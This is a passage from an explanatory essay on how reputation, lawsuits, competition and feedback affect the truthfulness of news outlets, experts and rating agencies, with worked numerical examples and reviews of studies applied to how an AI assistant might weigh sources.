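| None (p = 0.3, d = 0.9, r = 10) | 27 | Yes |
| Readers discover 5% of falsehoods | 4.5 | No |
| Readers forget after three periods | 7.3 | No |
| The publisher may soon close, so d = 0.5 | 3 | No |
| Exposure costs a tenth of the premium | 2.7 | No |

Readers also have to know whom to blame. Klein and Leffler assume that customers can identify each company. Otherwise, one company's shoddy goods damage the whole industry, and that company bears only part of the harm. They also assume that a disgraced company cannot return to the same industry under a new name, but on the web it can do so by buying a new address.

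The chance that a false report is discovered depends on the claim as well as the publisher. Anyone can compare a reported recall with the regulator's notice, but few people can check what an official said in private. An assistant could reasonably trust the same newspaper more about the recall than about the conversation.

Dishonest publishers benefit when readers forget past scandals and when new readers keep arriving who never heard about them. Klein and Leffler note that either would raise the premium needed to keep a company honest. An assistant that starts each search with no record of which sites were wrong last month is in the same position as a new reader.

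Finally, the publisher must expect to keep publishing. If everyone knows when a company will close, it will cheat in its last period because it has no future sales to protect. Customers expect this and will pay only for minimum quality in that period. The company then has nothing to protect in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the present. Uncertainty about the closing date can prevent this collapse. But the owner of a site built to influence a single election knows when it will close, though its readers may not.

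### Lawsuits

A source may also fear a court. If it has a probability q of having to pay damages of L, the honesty condition becomes:

g ≤ p × d × r ÷ (1 − d) + q × L

In the example with a 5% chance of discovery, the expected loss of reputation was 4.5. A 4% chance of paying 400 in damages adds an expected loss of 16, for a total of 20.5, just enough to deter a lie worth 20. Legal liability can therefore keep even an unknown source honest, such as the new manufacturer that would face a fine for a false recall notice.

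But somebody has to be able to sue. A manufacturer might sue a website that exaggerates its recall tenfold. It would hardly sue one that understates the recall, and a customer who kept a dangerous heater because of a low figure would struggle to win damages from a news agency. The fear of a libel suit therefore discourages printing a false 400,000 much more than a false 40,000. An assistant that trusts Reuters more because it can be sued should notice that Reuters mostly risks a suit for overstating the recall.

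American libel law also treats lies and mistakes differently. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court held that public officials suing for libel must show that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Later rulings extended this to other public figures. A careful publisher that makes an honest mistake about a senator is therefore unlikely to lose a libel suit in an American court.

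Even the risk of a very large liability does not always deter a source from spreading false claims. In 2023 Fox News agreed to pay about $787.5 million to Dominion Voting Systems, a maker of voting machines, over broadcasts claiming that Dominion had rigged the 2020 presidential election. The judge had already ruled that the claims were false. The network may have underestimated the legal risk, or feared losing viewers who wanted to hear the claims.

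### Carelessness and incompetence

Stakes can also encourage a publisher to check its stories, but less strongly than they deter lies. Suppose 10% of a newsroom's unchecked stories are wrong, readers discover 30% of the errors, and the newsroom loses future premiums worth 90 if an error is discovered. Skipping a check then has an expected cost of 0.1 × 0.3 × 90, or 2.7, so the newsroom will check a story only if doing so costs less than that. The same stakes would deter a lie worth up to 27, because a lie is certain to be false, while an unchecked story has only a 10% chance of being wrong.

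A penalty for being wrong can't give a source knowledge it lacks. A stock forecaster might stake her career on a prediction and still be no more accurate than a coin toss, in which case her report has a likelihood ratio of 1.

Feedback, meaning later evidence about whether a report was true, may help by persuading people who share unreliable news to stop. *Fighting Fake News with Peer Feedback* (Asako, Kamijo and colleagues, 2026) models social media users who receive news from sources of unknown quality and get likes or critical comments when they share it. In the model, users with unreliable sources gradually learn to stop sharing. But fake news spreads more when users care about their reputation than when they care about accuracy, so concern for reputation can work against feedback.

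### Do people punish false claims?

The honesty condition assumes that audiences stop trusting a source that misleads them. Several experiments have tested whether audiences respond this way to people who give advice or share news.

*Confidence as an expression of commitment* (Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, 2017) treats confidence as a way for speakers to put their reputation at risk. In three experiments, participants received the same advice from two people, one confident and one unconfident. They were more likely to follow the confident adviser, but when the advice proved wrong, they came to trust the unconfident adviser more. The third and fourth experiments also let participants choose an adviser for competence instead of confidence. Advisers chosen for either reason lost trust when their advice failed, but those chosen for confidence lost more. People seem to punish a speaker for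 inviting their trust as well as for being wrong.

Listeners are more forgiving of a mistaken speaker who had good evidence. In experiments reported in *Speaker trustworthiness* (Pozzi and Mazzarella, 2023), a confident speaker who was wrong regained trust if strong evidence had supported the claim, as when an eyewitness mistakes a passenger for an identical twin. A confident speaker who was right lost trust if the claim had been little more than a guess.

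Readers tend to blame an error on its original source, not on the news agency that repeated it. This seems fair, but it gives news agencies less reason to catch other people's errors. When the Associated Press repeated the highway regulator's inflated recall figures, it could point to an official source, and few readers would have blamed it. An agency probably has the least reputation at stake when it passes on an official number, which is also when its report sounds most authoritative.

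The penalty for being confident and wrong largely disappears when people cannot easily learn the truth. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. Each participant had a fictional adviser whose stated confidence averaged either 95% or 30%, and who was either right or wrong about the first five photographs. Participants learned the true weight after each of these, and gave low credibility ratings to advisers who had been confident and wrong. In a second study, information about the adviser's accuracy was either unavailable or costly, and confident advisers were persuasive whether or not they were right. Participants were also less interested in buying the record of a more confident adviser, so confidence made errors less likely to be discovered.

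Speakers can also appear confident without saying anything that others could prove wrong. In experiments by Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), reported in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, participants compared a confident person with a cautious one and then learned how well each had performed. They then rated people who had expressed overconfidence in words below cautious people, but still favored those who had conveyed it through their manner, unless the confidence was clearly tied to a falsifiable claim. Earlier studies by Kennedy, Anderson and Moore had found no penalty for overconfidence, and Tenney and colleagues think this was because confidence in those studies was mostly nonverbal.

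A publisher risks less of its reputation by asking in a headline whether a company hid a defect than by asserting that it did. An assistant can notice this wording without knowing anything about the publisher. An article that gives an exact number, a date and the regulator's name is easier to refute than one that says experts are worried, so its publisher has more to lose if the claims are false. The details are still weak evidence if nobody is likely to check them.

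*Why do so few people share fake news?* (Altay, Hacquin and Mercier, 2020) measured how much trust a source loses after a single false story. In the first experiment, 1,040 Americans saw news from an unfamiliar outlet or acquaintance and rated their trust in the source on a seven-point scale. One fake story after three real ones lowered trust by 0.98 points, while one real story after three fake ones raised it by only 0.30. In a second experiment, with 1,532 people, a fake story that favoured the participant's own party lowered trust by 0.95 points, about as much as a politically neutral one.

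In two further experiments, people said how much they would want to be paid to share particular stories. In the first, with 469 participants, about 66% on average wanted at least $10 to share a politically neutral fake story from their own account. They asked for less if an anonymous account would share it, which suggests that reputation was part of their concern. In the second, which used news about COVID-19 and had 142 participants, an average of 71% wanted payment to share a fake story, but about 57% also wanted payment to share a real one, which means that much of the reluctance had nothing to do with falsehood.

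Participants said what they would share, but may act differently in practice. An article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, suggests that some groups may even penalise members who refuse to share the group's false stories. The experiments also made falsehood fairly easy to notice, because the researchers chose fake stories that earlier participants had rated as much less accurate than the real ones. A reader who sees "400,000 heaters" has no such clue, and will not punish a false figure that looks as plausible as the true one.

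### What retractions cost scientists

Scientific retractions show how a public failure affects a career. In *The Career Effects of Scandal* (2017), Pierre Azoulay, Alessandro Bonatti and Joshua Krieger compared scientists who had a paper retracted with similar scientists who had not. After a retraction, citations to the scientists' earlier, unretracted papers fell by about 10% relative to the comparison group.

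This is far from the total loss that the honesty condition assumes. If an exposed source lost only 10% of its future premiums in the worked example, it would lose 9 even if discovery were certain, which is less than the 20 it would gain by lying. A scientist who commits fraud may also lose a job or a grant, as well as citations. But an assistant that assumes one false claim would ruin a researcher is probably overestimating the threat.

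Eminent scientists were penalized more than less prominent ones when a retraction involved fraud or misconduct, but the study found no such difference when the retraction followed an honest mistake. A famous scientist therefore seems to have more to lose than a less prominent one from cheating, but not from being wrong, so an assistant has better grounds for trusting her honesty than her conclusions.

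Susan Feng Lu and colleagues found in *The Retraction Penalty* (2013) that retractions reduced citations to an author's earlier work, but not when the author had reported the problem. Authors who report their own errors may also differ from others in ways that protect their reputations. But if the reporting itself protects them, an assistant that trusted a source less for every published correction would discourage a practice that makes the source's other claims easier to trust.

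## When does protecting a reputation make a source less truthful?

The honesty condition assumes that readers discover at least some falsehoods. On many subjects they never learn the truth, but they still judge sources, partly by whether a report sounds right. A source that wants a good reputation then has a reason to tell readers what they already believe. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) models a news market in which this happens even though readers care only about the truth and outlets care only about profit.

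### Why surprising news looks like bad reporting

Suppose a newspaper reports that scientists have achieved cold fusion. Readers who think this very unlikely will conclude that the paper has poor information. Their reasoning is sound because inaccurate sources contradict the truth more often than accurate ones do. A reader who is fairly sure of the truth should therefore expect inaccurate sources to contradict her more often.

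The same model applies to a less dramatic story. Suppose readers think there is a 70% chance that a popular heater is safe. Excellent outlets always find out the truth and report it. The rest are ordinary, and their investigations are right 80% of the time. Each outlet knows which kind it is, but readers do not. Outlets with better reputations earn more later.

Readers think the heater is 70% likely to be safe, so they expect an excellent outlet to report "safe" 70% of the time. They expect an honest ordinary outlet to do so only 62% of the time: 56% from correct findings (0.7 × 0.8) and 6% from mistaken ones (0.3 × 0.2). A "safe" report is therefore slightly more typical of an excellent outlet. If readers initially give an outlet a 50% chance of being excellent, a "safe" report raises that to 53% and a "dangerous" report lowers it to 44%.

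An ordinary outlet that finds evidence of danger would thus look better if it reported that the heater was safe. But if ordinary outlets always did this, only excellent ones would report danger, so reporting danger would prove that an outlet was excellent. In the model's equilibrium, both reports earn the same reputation. This happens when ordinary outlets also report "safe" 70% of the time, which they do by misreporting some of their findings of danger.

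Let t be the readers' prior probability for the expected answer, and let q be the accuracy of an ordinary outlet's findings. With no feedback, the outlet misreports a finding that contradicts readers' expectations with probability:

(2t − 1)(1 − q) ÷ [t(1 − q) + (1 − t)q]

The numerator is the gap between 70% and 62%, and the denominator is how often the outlet finds danger. If readers are 70% sure that the heater is safe (t = 0.7) and the outlet's findings are right 80% of the time (q = 0.8), the result is 0.08 ÷ 0.38, or about 21%. Raising t to 0.75 increases the result to 29%, while raising q to 0.9 instead reduces it to 12%. The formula holds when t is between 0.5 and q. It doesn't include the proportion of excellent outlets, so even a small chance that an outlet is excellent creates the incentive.

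The ordinary outlet's overall accuracy drops only from 80% to 78%, but most of the loss comes from cases where the truth is surprising. When the heater really is dangerous, the outlet reports the danger 63% of the time instead of 80%.

Misreporting also lowers the likelihood ratio for only one kind of report. When an ordinary outlet is honest, a report of either kind has a ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. After the misreporting, the ratio for "safe" falls to about 2.3, because the outlet sometimes reports "safe" when it has found evidence of danger. The ratio for "dangerous" is still 4, because the outlet suppresses the same share of correct and mistaken findings of danger. An assistant should therefore discount a report that fits what the outlet's audience already believed, and give full weight to one that does not.

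Slanting reports toward what readers expect can hurt outlets as well as readers, because readers would pay more for honest reports. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that if excellent outlets are rare enough, requiring every outlet to report honestly could raise profits. An outlet cannot solve the problem by promising to be honest, because it will be tempted to slant its reports again as soon as it finds something its readers do not expect.

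### Feedback and competition

In another version of this example, readers may learn whether the heater was safe. Excellent outlets are never wrong, so a wrong report shows that the outlet is ordinary and destroys its reputation. A report that proves right raises the chance that the outlet is excellent from 50% to 56%.

An ordinary outlet that shared its readers' expectations and then found evidence of danger would put the chance of danger at 63%. If readers are certain to learn the truth, reporting danger gives the outlet an expected reputation of about 35% (63% of 56%) and reporting "safe" gives it about 20%, so it gains 15 points by being honest. If readers are certain not to learn the truth, reporting "safe" gives it 53% and reporting danger gives it 44%, so it gains 9 points by misreporting. Assuming that profit rises in proportion to reputation, the outlet does better by being honest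 once the chance that readers will learn the truth exceeds about 38%. Below that level, it misreports less often as the chance rises.

Rival outlets can supply the feedback. In an extended version of the model, one outlet has a scoop, and the others later learn the truth and publish their own reports. Since these other outlets are certain of the facts, they have no reason to distort them. When there are more of them, a reader is more likely to see one of their reports, so the first outlet takes a greater risk by misreporting the scoop.

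This works only if the outlets have separate owners. If one company owns them all and readers judge them together, every outlet will confirm the first report, even a false one, because a contradiction would show that the company's outlets are not excellent. Extra outlets then add no feedback. If the five small websites in the recall case share an owner, their agreement may show only that the owner is avoiding embarrassment.

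Competition can also push an outlet to publish because it fears losing a story. In 2004 CBS delayed broadcasting photographs of abuse at Abu Ghraib prison for two weeks at the request of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It aired them once it learned that Seymour Hersh was working on the same story for the *New Yorker*. Later that year CBS reported on George W. Bush's National Guard service using documents that may have been fabricated, and four employees eventually resigned. In Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle*, Shapiro suggests that CBS might not have responded this way if it had owned every outlet.

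When readers fall into two groups with opposing views, the market may split, with each group reading an outlet that leans its way. But in the model, an outlet with equal numbers of readers from both groups reports honestly, because any report that impresses one group will put off the other. Knowing whether an outlet's readers agree with one another might therefore help an assistant judge whether the outlet slants its reports, although the model also allows both groups to choose honest outlets.

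### Evidence for the model

People judge sources by whether they agree with them. In a 2002 survey by the Pew Research Center, nearly 30% of conservatives said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported, compared with less than 15% of liberals. For National Public Radio, the figures were less than 20% of conservatives and more than 35% of liberals. Scientists seem to do this too. Those in a 1993 study by Jonathan Koehler rated experiments more highly when the results matched their own views on a controversial question.

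These findings fit the model, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that people enjoy hearing they are right. Gentzkow and Shapiro tried to separate the two using sports coverage, where readers have strong loyalties but quickly learn the results. If newspapers simply flattered their readers, the *New York Times* sports editors would favour New York's football teams. Between 1994 and 2000, after allowing for the betting odds, they picked the Giants to win more often than average and the Jets less often. *Boston Globe* writers favoured the local Patriots more than average, but favoured some other teams even more. The results suggest that fast feedback discourages newspapers from flattering their readers, though two newspapers are a small sample.

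Weather forecasts also get quick feedback, and they are very reliable. When forecasters give a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time. This is weaker support for the model, since forecasters may do well because they have good data and people plan around their predictions.

Gentzkow and Shapiro measured how evenly 74 local television stations divided speaking time between George W. Bush and Al Gore in the month before the 2000 election. Each additional station broadcasting local news in a market was associated with a fall in imbalance of about a third of a standard deviation. The pattern held after they controlled for region, population and income. But equal time doesn't show that coverage was accurate, because a station could divide its time evenly while reporting falsehoods about both candidates.

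Later work on stock analysts tests the effect of competition better. Analysts tend to forecast company earnings too optimistically, partly because companies prefer to do business with banks whose analysts praise them. In *Competition and Bias* (2010), Hong and Kacperczyk studied 15 mergers of brokerage firms, after which the merged firm often dismissed one of two analysts covering the same stock. Losing about one analyst raised the average optimism of the forecasts for a stock by 0.15% of its share price, relative to similar stocks. That is small compared with a typical bias of about 3%, but the effect was much stronger for stocks with five or fewer analysts. Optimism also rose among analysts at firms that had not merged, so the merged firms' choice of whom to keep cannot explain the increase. The study shows that competition restrains bias, but it is weaker evidence for Gentzkow and Shapiro's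 mechanism because these analysts were mostly pleasing companies rather than readers.

Competition seems to reduce bias only in the claims that rivals check. *Does Crowdsourced Research Discipline Sell-Side Analysts?* (Jame, Markov and Wolfe, 2017) found that after Estimize, a website that collects short-term earnings forecasts from the public, began covering a company, professional analysts' short-term forecasts for that company became less biased. Their longer-term forecasts and recommendations did not. An assistant should not assume that a source with a good record on next quarter's earnings is equally careful when forecasting the next five years.

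Even fast feedback leaves some bias. *Forecasting in a Polarized World* (2026) finds that analysts interpret chief executives' statements through their own political views, although the company's results soon show who was right. An analyst may not notice this bias, in which case the fear of exposure cannot remove it.

Newspapers also match their readers' politics. In a later study, Gentzkow and Shapiro counted partisan phrases, such as "personal accounts" for the privatization of Social Security, and compared each paper's language with political donations in the areas it served (Marginal Revolution, *Is “media bias” just good business?*, 2006). According to the Chicago Maroon, they found that readers' preferences shaped a paper's slant more than its owners' politics did. The finding does not show whether readers wanted agreement for its own sake or mistook it for accuracy.

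Whether more outlets would reduce bias depends on the answer. *Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) surveys the theory, including rival models in which readers enjoy having their views confirmed. In one of them, two competing outlets become more extreme than their most extreme readers. The survey concludes that the effect of competition on bias is ambiguous in general. An assistant that finds many competing outlets on a subject therefore cannot conclude that competition has made them less biased.

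### Copying, shading and cashing in

Concern for reputation can also make experts copy one another. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein model two managers who decide in turn whether to invest. Able managers tend to see the same evidence, while less able ones see only noise, so a manager who disagrees with a colleague looks less able. If both make the same choice and it fails, they can blame bad luck. The second manager may therefore follow the first even when her own evidence points the other way. This incentive remains even though employers eventually see how the investment turned out, because they judge a manager less harshly for a shared mistake.

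If one manager always copies another, the copier's agreement adds no evidence. Ten banks that forecast the same growth rate may supply little more evidence than one. A lone forecaster who disagrees risks their reputation, so they may have unusually strong evidence.

A forecaster may disagree with others to attract attention. Hong and Kacperczyk note that in models of contests that reward the most accurate forecast, forecasters move their predictions away from one another's. An assistant would need to know how a forecaster earns her reputation before it could tell whether to discount her agreement or her dissent.

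Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen show in *Reputational Cheap Talk* that even a single expert may be able to credibly communicate only part of what she knows. If listeners took her forecasts at face value, she could often look better informed by adjusting them, so listeners allow for such adjustments.

More competition could lead analysts to copy each other more. *Does Competition Induce Hardworking or Herding?* proposes that analysts with fewer rivals worry less about their careers, rely more on their own information and so make more accurate forecasts. It also offers an opposing hypothesis that analysts with fewer rivals work less hard and become less accurate.

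In Stephen Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001), an honest adviser lies so that people will listen to her later. His example is a social scientist who is not racist but concludes that affirmative action is a poor policy. If she says so, the policymaker may take her for a racist and ignore her later advice, so she recommends the policy. A safety researcher who once worked for a heater company could face the same problem. If she finds a heater safe, people may think the company paid her to say so, so she may overstate the danger. When advisers care enough about their reputations, their advice conveys no information.

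A good reputation can also be worth exploiting. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque, 1992) considers people, such as company insiders and financial columnists, who can profit by misleading investors. Because these people have imperfect information, investors cannot tell their lies from honest mistakes.

Suppose investors are 90% sure that an insider is honest. Honest insiders' tips are right 80% of the time, and dishonest insiders' tips are right half the time. A wrong tip multiplies the odds of honesty by 0.2 ÷ 0.5, which reduces them from 9:1 to 3.6:1, or about 78%. Two accurate tips bring the probability back to about 90%, and the insider can mislead investors again. If honest insiders never made mistakes, one wrong tip would prove the insider dishonest and end the scheme. Sources can therefore exploit a good reputation more easily on subjects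 where honest experts are often wrong.

### The battle of Samarra

All these models treat a report as a statement that could turn out to be false, but an outlet can mislead readers without making one. In late 2003 American troops fought a battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra. Gentzkow and Shapiro compare how three outlets began their reports:

- Fox News reported that US forces had killed "at least 54 Iraqis" and captured eight while fending off ambushes.
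- The *New York Times* reported that American commanders had vowed the killing of "as many as 54 insurgents" would serve as a lesson, but that Iraqis disputed the death toll and said anger would grow.
- Al Jazeera reported that the military claimed to have killed 54 Iraqis but admitted having no proof. It said the only corpses at the city's hospital were those of civilians, including a child.

The three accounts leave very different impressions, yet all could be literally true. Only Fox mentioned the prisoners, only the *Times* mentioned Iraqi anger, and only Al Jazeera mentioned the corpses. Gentzkow and colleagues call this filtering, as opposed to distortion. If Fox had said that the hospital held no dead civilians, either Fox or Al Jazeera would have been wrong, and a visitor to the hospital could have found out which. But no outlet had risked its reputation on a claim that another had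 denied.

Every reporter has to leave something out, and readers making different decisions may reasonably want different facts, so filtering is not always harmful. But an assistant that chose the outlet with the most to lose would also adopt that outlet's selection of facts. If it read all three outlets, it could write that the US military claimed 54 deaths, that Iraqis disputed the number, and that Al Jazeera found only civilian bodies at the hospital. This answer is more informative than any of the three openings, and the assistant can write it without deciding which outlet is most reputable.

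### Bounded distrust

Alexander's idea of bounded distrust is that a biased source will cross some lines but not others, so a reader who knows which can still learn from it. Another of his examples is a *Washington Post* article that portrayed Abraham Lincoln as a friend and admirer of Karl Marx. The body of the article stayed close to the literal truth. It said Lincoln was almost certainly reading Marx regularly, since he read a newspaper that published Marx. It also cited a US ambassador's friendly reply to Marx's group without mentioning that it was a form letter. A few people wrote rebuttals, and then the matter was forgotten.

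Alexander thinks a conservative who noticed all this could still believe the same newspaper when it reported that the 2020 election was not rigged, because every major institution had scrutinized the election and election experts had plainly said it was fair. He also draws conclusions from what experts decline to say. By his account, Swedish academics made trouble for researchers who found high rates of some crimes among immigrants, but no group of criminologists signed a statement that the finding was false. Since experts seem reluctant to sign plainly untrue statements, he gives considerable weight to the ones they do sign, such as those on global warming.

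Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the penalties for breaking Alexander's rules have shrunk. In *On Bounded Distrust*, he describes the rules as largely accurate for 1995 but out of date by 2022. He doubts that a network would face a giant scandal for naming the wrong suspect in a shooting, and expects people would forget the error within weeks. He also warns that a source may sacrifice its credibility for a single lie when enough is at stake, which he calls using its "One Time". His shorter guide, *how to bounded distrust*, adds that an outlet faces no penalty for breaking a rule if every other outlet is breaking it too. Alexander and Mowshowitz both argue from examples they selected, and neither measures how large the penalties are.

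In a later post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, *Sorry, I Still Think I Am Right About The Media Very Rarely Lying*, Alexander argues that even conspiracy sites mostly misuse true facts. One Infowars article claimed that nobody died in the Sandy Hook school shooting because an FBI report listed no murders in the town that year. The report did list none, apparently because it used local police figures and the state police had handled the case. Readers objected that Infowars might have become more careful after a jury awarded $965 million against it for defamation over its Sandy Hook claims. Although it came about ten years after the shooting, the award complicates Alexander's argument because it shows that a publisher can pay heavily for a false conclusion drawn from a genuine document.

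Outlets can also mislead readers by accurately reporting someone else's false claim. Before the 2003 invasion, the *New York Times* accurately reported an Iraqi defector's account of secret weapons sites, but the defector was probably lying. An assistant should treat the newspaper's reputation mainly as evidence that the defector gave this account, and less as evidence that the sites existed.

Mowshowitz recommends asking what an article would have included if it were true. A commenter tried this on a Reuters report about protesters who stormed government buildings in Brazil in 2023. The report mentioned no frightened or injured staff, which under Mowshowitz's rules implied that the buildings were empty. Another outlet confirmed that Congress was in recess and its building mostly empty. But the commenter said the rules also suggested some conclusions that would normally have sounded like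 a conspiracy theory. An assistant that reasoned this way from every omission would probably infer many events that never happened.

### Which claims do stakes make more reliable?

The models suggest different answers for different kinds of claim, even when the same newspaper makes them all.

| Claim | Will readers learn the truth? | Likely effect of concern for reputation |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator has recalled 40,000 heaters | Yes, from the notice | More accurate reporting |
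| It will probably rain tomorrow | Yes, within a day | More accurate reporting |
| The economy will grow by 2% next year | Yes, but forecasters can share the blame | Fewer wild guesses, more copying |
| A tax cut caused last year's growth | Rarely | Reports that match readers' beliefs |
| An official privately doubts that the heater is safe | Almost never | Little protection against invention |
| Some experts are worried about the heater | There is little to disprove | Little effect on what the article leaves out |

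In the tax cut example, an assistant can still learn from a newspaper's concern for its reputation if the assistant knows what the paper's readers believe. Readers who mostly support tax cuts will think their paper less reliable when it reports that this one failed. If the paper reports the failure anyway, the report deserves more weight than the same report from a paper whose readers expected the cut to fail.

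## How well does reputation predict accuracy in news and science?

Researchers who study whether reputable sources are more accurate measure accuracy in very different ways. Many compare one organisation's opinion of a news site with another's, which shows how far the organisations agree. A few check individual articles against the evidence. In science, researchers can repeat an experiment, or at least check how carefully it was designed. Reputation looks much more useful in the studies of agreement than in those that check particular articles or experiments.

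### How raters score a website

A domain rating scores the reliability of a whole website, not single articles. NewsGuard's analysts, who are trained journalists, give each site up to 100 points. A site gets either all of the points for a criterion or none, according to NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Avoids significant false or badly misleading content | 22 |
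| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and funding | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Names the people in charge | 5 |
| Names its writers | 5 |

NewsGuard calls a site unreliable if it scores below 60. A site that failed only the two heaviest criteria would lose 40 points and score 60, just enough to pass. In practice it would probably also fail the deceptive-headlines criterion and drop to 50. Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025) audited the database in *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard* and found that the criteria for false content and deceptive headlines largely measure the same thing.

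NewsGuard awards a quarter of its points for transparency, which is easier to observe than accuracy. The hobbyist who logs recalls under a pseudonym would lose 17.5 points for hiding the site's owner, editor and writer. NewsGuard also expects at least one published correction a year from any site more than a year old, so a hobbyist with no errors to correct could lose another 12.5 points and end up with 70 out of 100. NewsGuard acknowledges a related weakness in how it scores professional sites in dangerous countries, which lose five points for protecting their reporters' names.

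Media Bias/Fact Check, another widely used rater, scores factual reporting from 0 (best) to 10. Its *Methodology* bases 40% of the score on failed fact checks, 25% each on sourcing and transparency, and 10% on one-sidedness. An outlet that scored 4, 6, 7 and 6 on these, in that order, would get 5.45 (1.6 + 1.5 + 1.75 + 0.6) and be labeled "Mixed". Reviewers read at least ten headlines and five full stories, and often more.

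The fact-check score counts failures over five years without dividing by how much the outlet published. Suppose a large agency runs 300 stories a day and fails ten fact checks over that period, while a small site runs one story a day and fails nine. The agency gets the worse score, even though it failed on about 0.002% of its stories and the small site failed on about 0.5%. Corrected errors do not count, which helps careful outlets, but fact-checkers look harder at famous outlets than at obscure ones.

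Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, ran into this problem when it built its own scores. The BBC appeared more than 100 times in its database of disputed web pages, partly because it publishes so much and partly because its guests sometimes say false things. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* therefore divides each site's total by its monthly traffic. This is better than a raw count, but traffic is an imperfect measure of output because a site with few readers can still publish many articles.

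Media Bias/Fact Check issues a separate credibility rating that counts popularity directly. An outlet gets up to four points for factual reporting, three for political balance, two for traffic and one for having existed for ten years. In a worked example, the *Bangkok Post* gets only one point for its "Mixed" factual record but five for balance, traffic and age. Six points is the minimum for "High", but the paper loses one because Thailand restricts the press, so it is rated "Medium".

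Neither organisation measures a source's track record in the strict sense. Ad Fontes Media comes closer because its analysts rate individual articles and shows, then combine those ratings into a score for the source.

### Do the raters agree?

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser et al., 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings. The largest, NewsGuard's, covered 8,178 websites, and the smallest, by professional fact-checkers, covered 60. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 means that two sets rise and fall together exactly and 0 means that they show no such pattern.

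The researchers then combined the ratings into a single list of 11,520 websites. Most sites lacked a rating from most of the six sources, so they first estimated the missing ratings from the existing ones. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the ratings that captured the most variation, which was 68%. On a scale from 0 to 1, Reuters scored 1.00, the *New York Times* 0.86, Fox News 0.53, Breitbart 0.30, Infowars 0.05 and Natural News 0.00. The public list leaves out NewsGuard's ratings because NewsGuard does not allow others to publish scores that include them, but omitting them made little difference to the results.

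Raters can agree on the order of websites and still disagree about which ones are acceptable. If every site scoring below 0.60 counts as unreliable, 80% of the sites in the fact-checkers' set fail, but only 29% of those in Ad Fontes Media's set do. Much of that gap probably reflects which sites each group chose to rate. Even so, a developer who applied one set's cut-off to another would block very different parts of the web.

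Pratelli and Petrocchi (2022), in *A Structured Analysis of Journalistic Evaluations for News Source Reliability*, found a similar pattern in Italy. NewsGuard and the nonprofit Global Disinformation Index gave the same verdict on 24 of 31 outlets, or 77%. If they had assigned the same numbers of passes and failures at random, they would have agreed on about 61%. NewsGuard passed all seven disputed outlets, and the Index failed them. The disagreements were mostly about whether an outlet had adequate policies on issues such as editorial independence and ownership, which is surprising because those policies should be visible on the outlet's website.

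Lin and colleagues suggest that experts agree because the differences between sites are real. This is plausible for the extremes, since groups using different criteria all put Natural News far below Reuters. But raters can also agree because they share a mistake. If they all undervalue small or foreign outlets, their ratings will match, and averaging them will preserve the error, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge.

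Raters also borrow from one another. Science Feedback's consensus score averages dozens of lists, including Lin and colleagues' combined list. It also counts Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes Media separately, although that list already includes both. Agreement between such ratings, like agreement between copied news reports, is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

Some of the lists record reputation itself. Science Feedback gives the maximum score to 892 universities because they appear in a ranking of academic excellence, and to news outlets that enough survey respondents say they trust. It also scores newspapers using their short descriptions in the French weekly *Courrier International*, and a phrase such as "newspaper of record" earns full marks. If an assistant cited such a score to justify trusting famous newspapers, its argument would be partly circular,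 because the score partly reflects their fame.

*A data-driven approach to supporting fact-checking and mitigating misinformation and disinformation* (2026) also shows that experts' judgements partly follow a site's standing among other sites. Its machine-learning system predicts experts' ratings from features of websites, with moderate success on test data. The most useful features come from PageRank, a measure of how many other sites link to a site and how well linked those sites are. This doesn't show that the experts are wrong, since editors may link to a site because it is accurate.

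### Large audiences and mixed audiences

In *Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking*, Bhadani, Yamaya and colleagues (2020) compared NewsGuard's scores with the browsing records of 6,890 Americans. A site's score had a correlation of only 0.03 with its number of visitors and 0.05 with its page views. An assistant that used audience size as a proxy for reputation could therefore predict almost nothing about a site's NewsGuard score, and it is hard to see why Media Bias/Fact Check should award points for traffic.

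The political mix of the audience was more informative. Members of the browsing panel had placed themselves on a scale from 1 for strong Democrats to 7 for strong Republicans. The researchers measured how spread out each site's visitors were on this scale by calculating the variance of their positions. The variance is 0 if all of a site's visitors are at 6, and 9 if half are at 1 and half at 7. With the audience's average position held constant, the correlation between this variance and NewsGuard's score was 0.38. It fell to 0.22 when the researchers gave frequent visitors more weight.

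This result fits Gentzkow and Shapiro's prediction that an outlet with readers on both sides has less reason to slant its reports. But the relationship was much stronger among sites with mostly Republican audiences than among those with mostly Democratic ones, and their model doesn't explain why. The correlation of 0.38 also means that audience mix accounts for only about 14% of the variation in scores.

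Bhadani and colleagues also tested a recommendation system that favoured sites with mixed audiences. It suggested sites that were more trustworthy than the standard version's but slightly less relevant to users. The study again used NewsGuard scores to measure trustworthiness, and did not check whether the articles on those sites were true.

### Checking the articles

Park, Ellezhuthil and colleagues (2023), in *Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies*, did check the articles. They sampled 1,000 from the first ten days of February 2018, half from sources labelled "real" based on NewsGuard's ratings and half from sources labelled "fake", with the political left and right equally represented. A journalism professor and two doctoral students, one of them a former professional fact-checker, developed the coding rules, and the students assessed the articles.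 They excluded articles that were not about American politics, took no political side or could not be verified.

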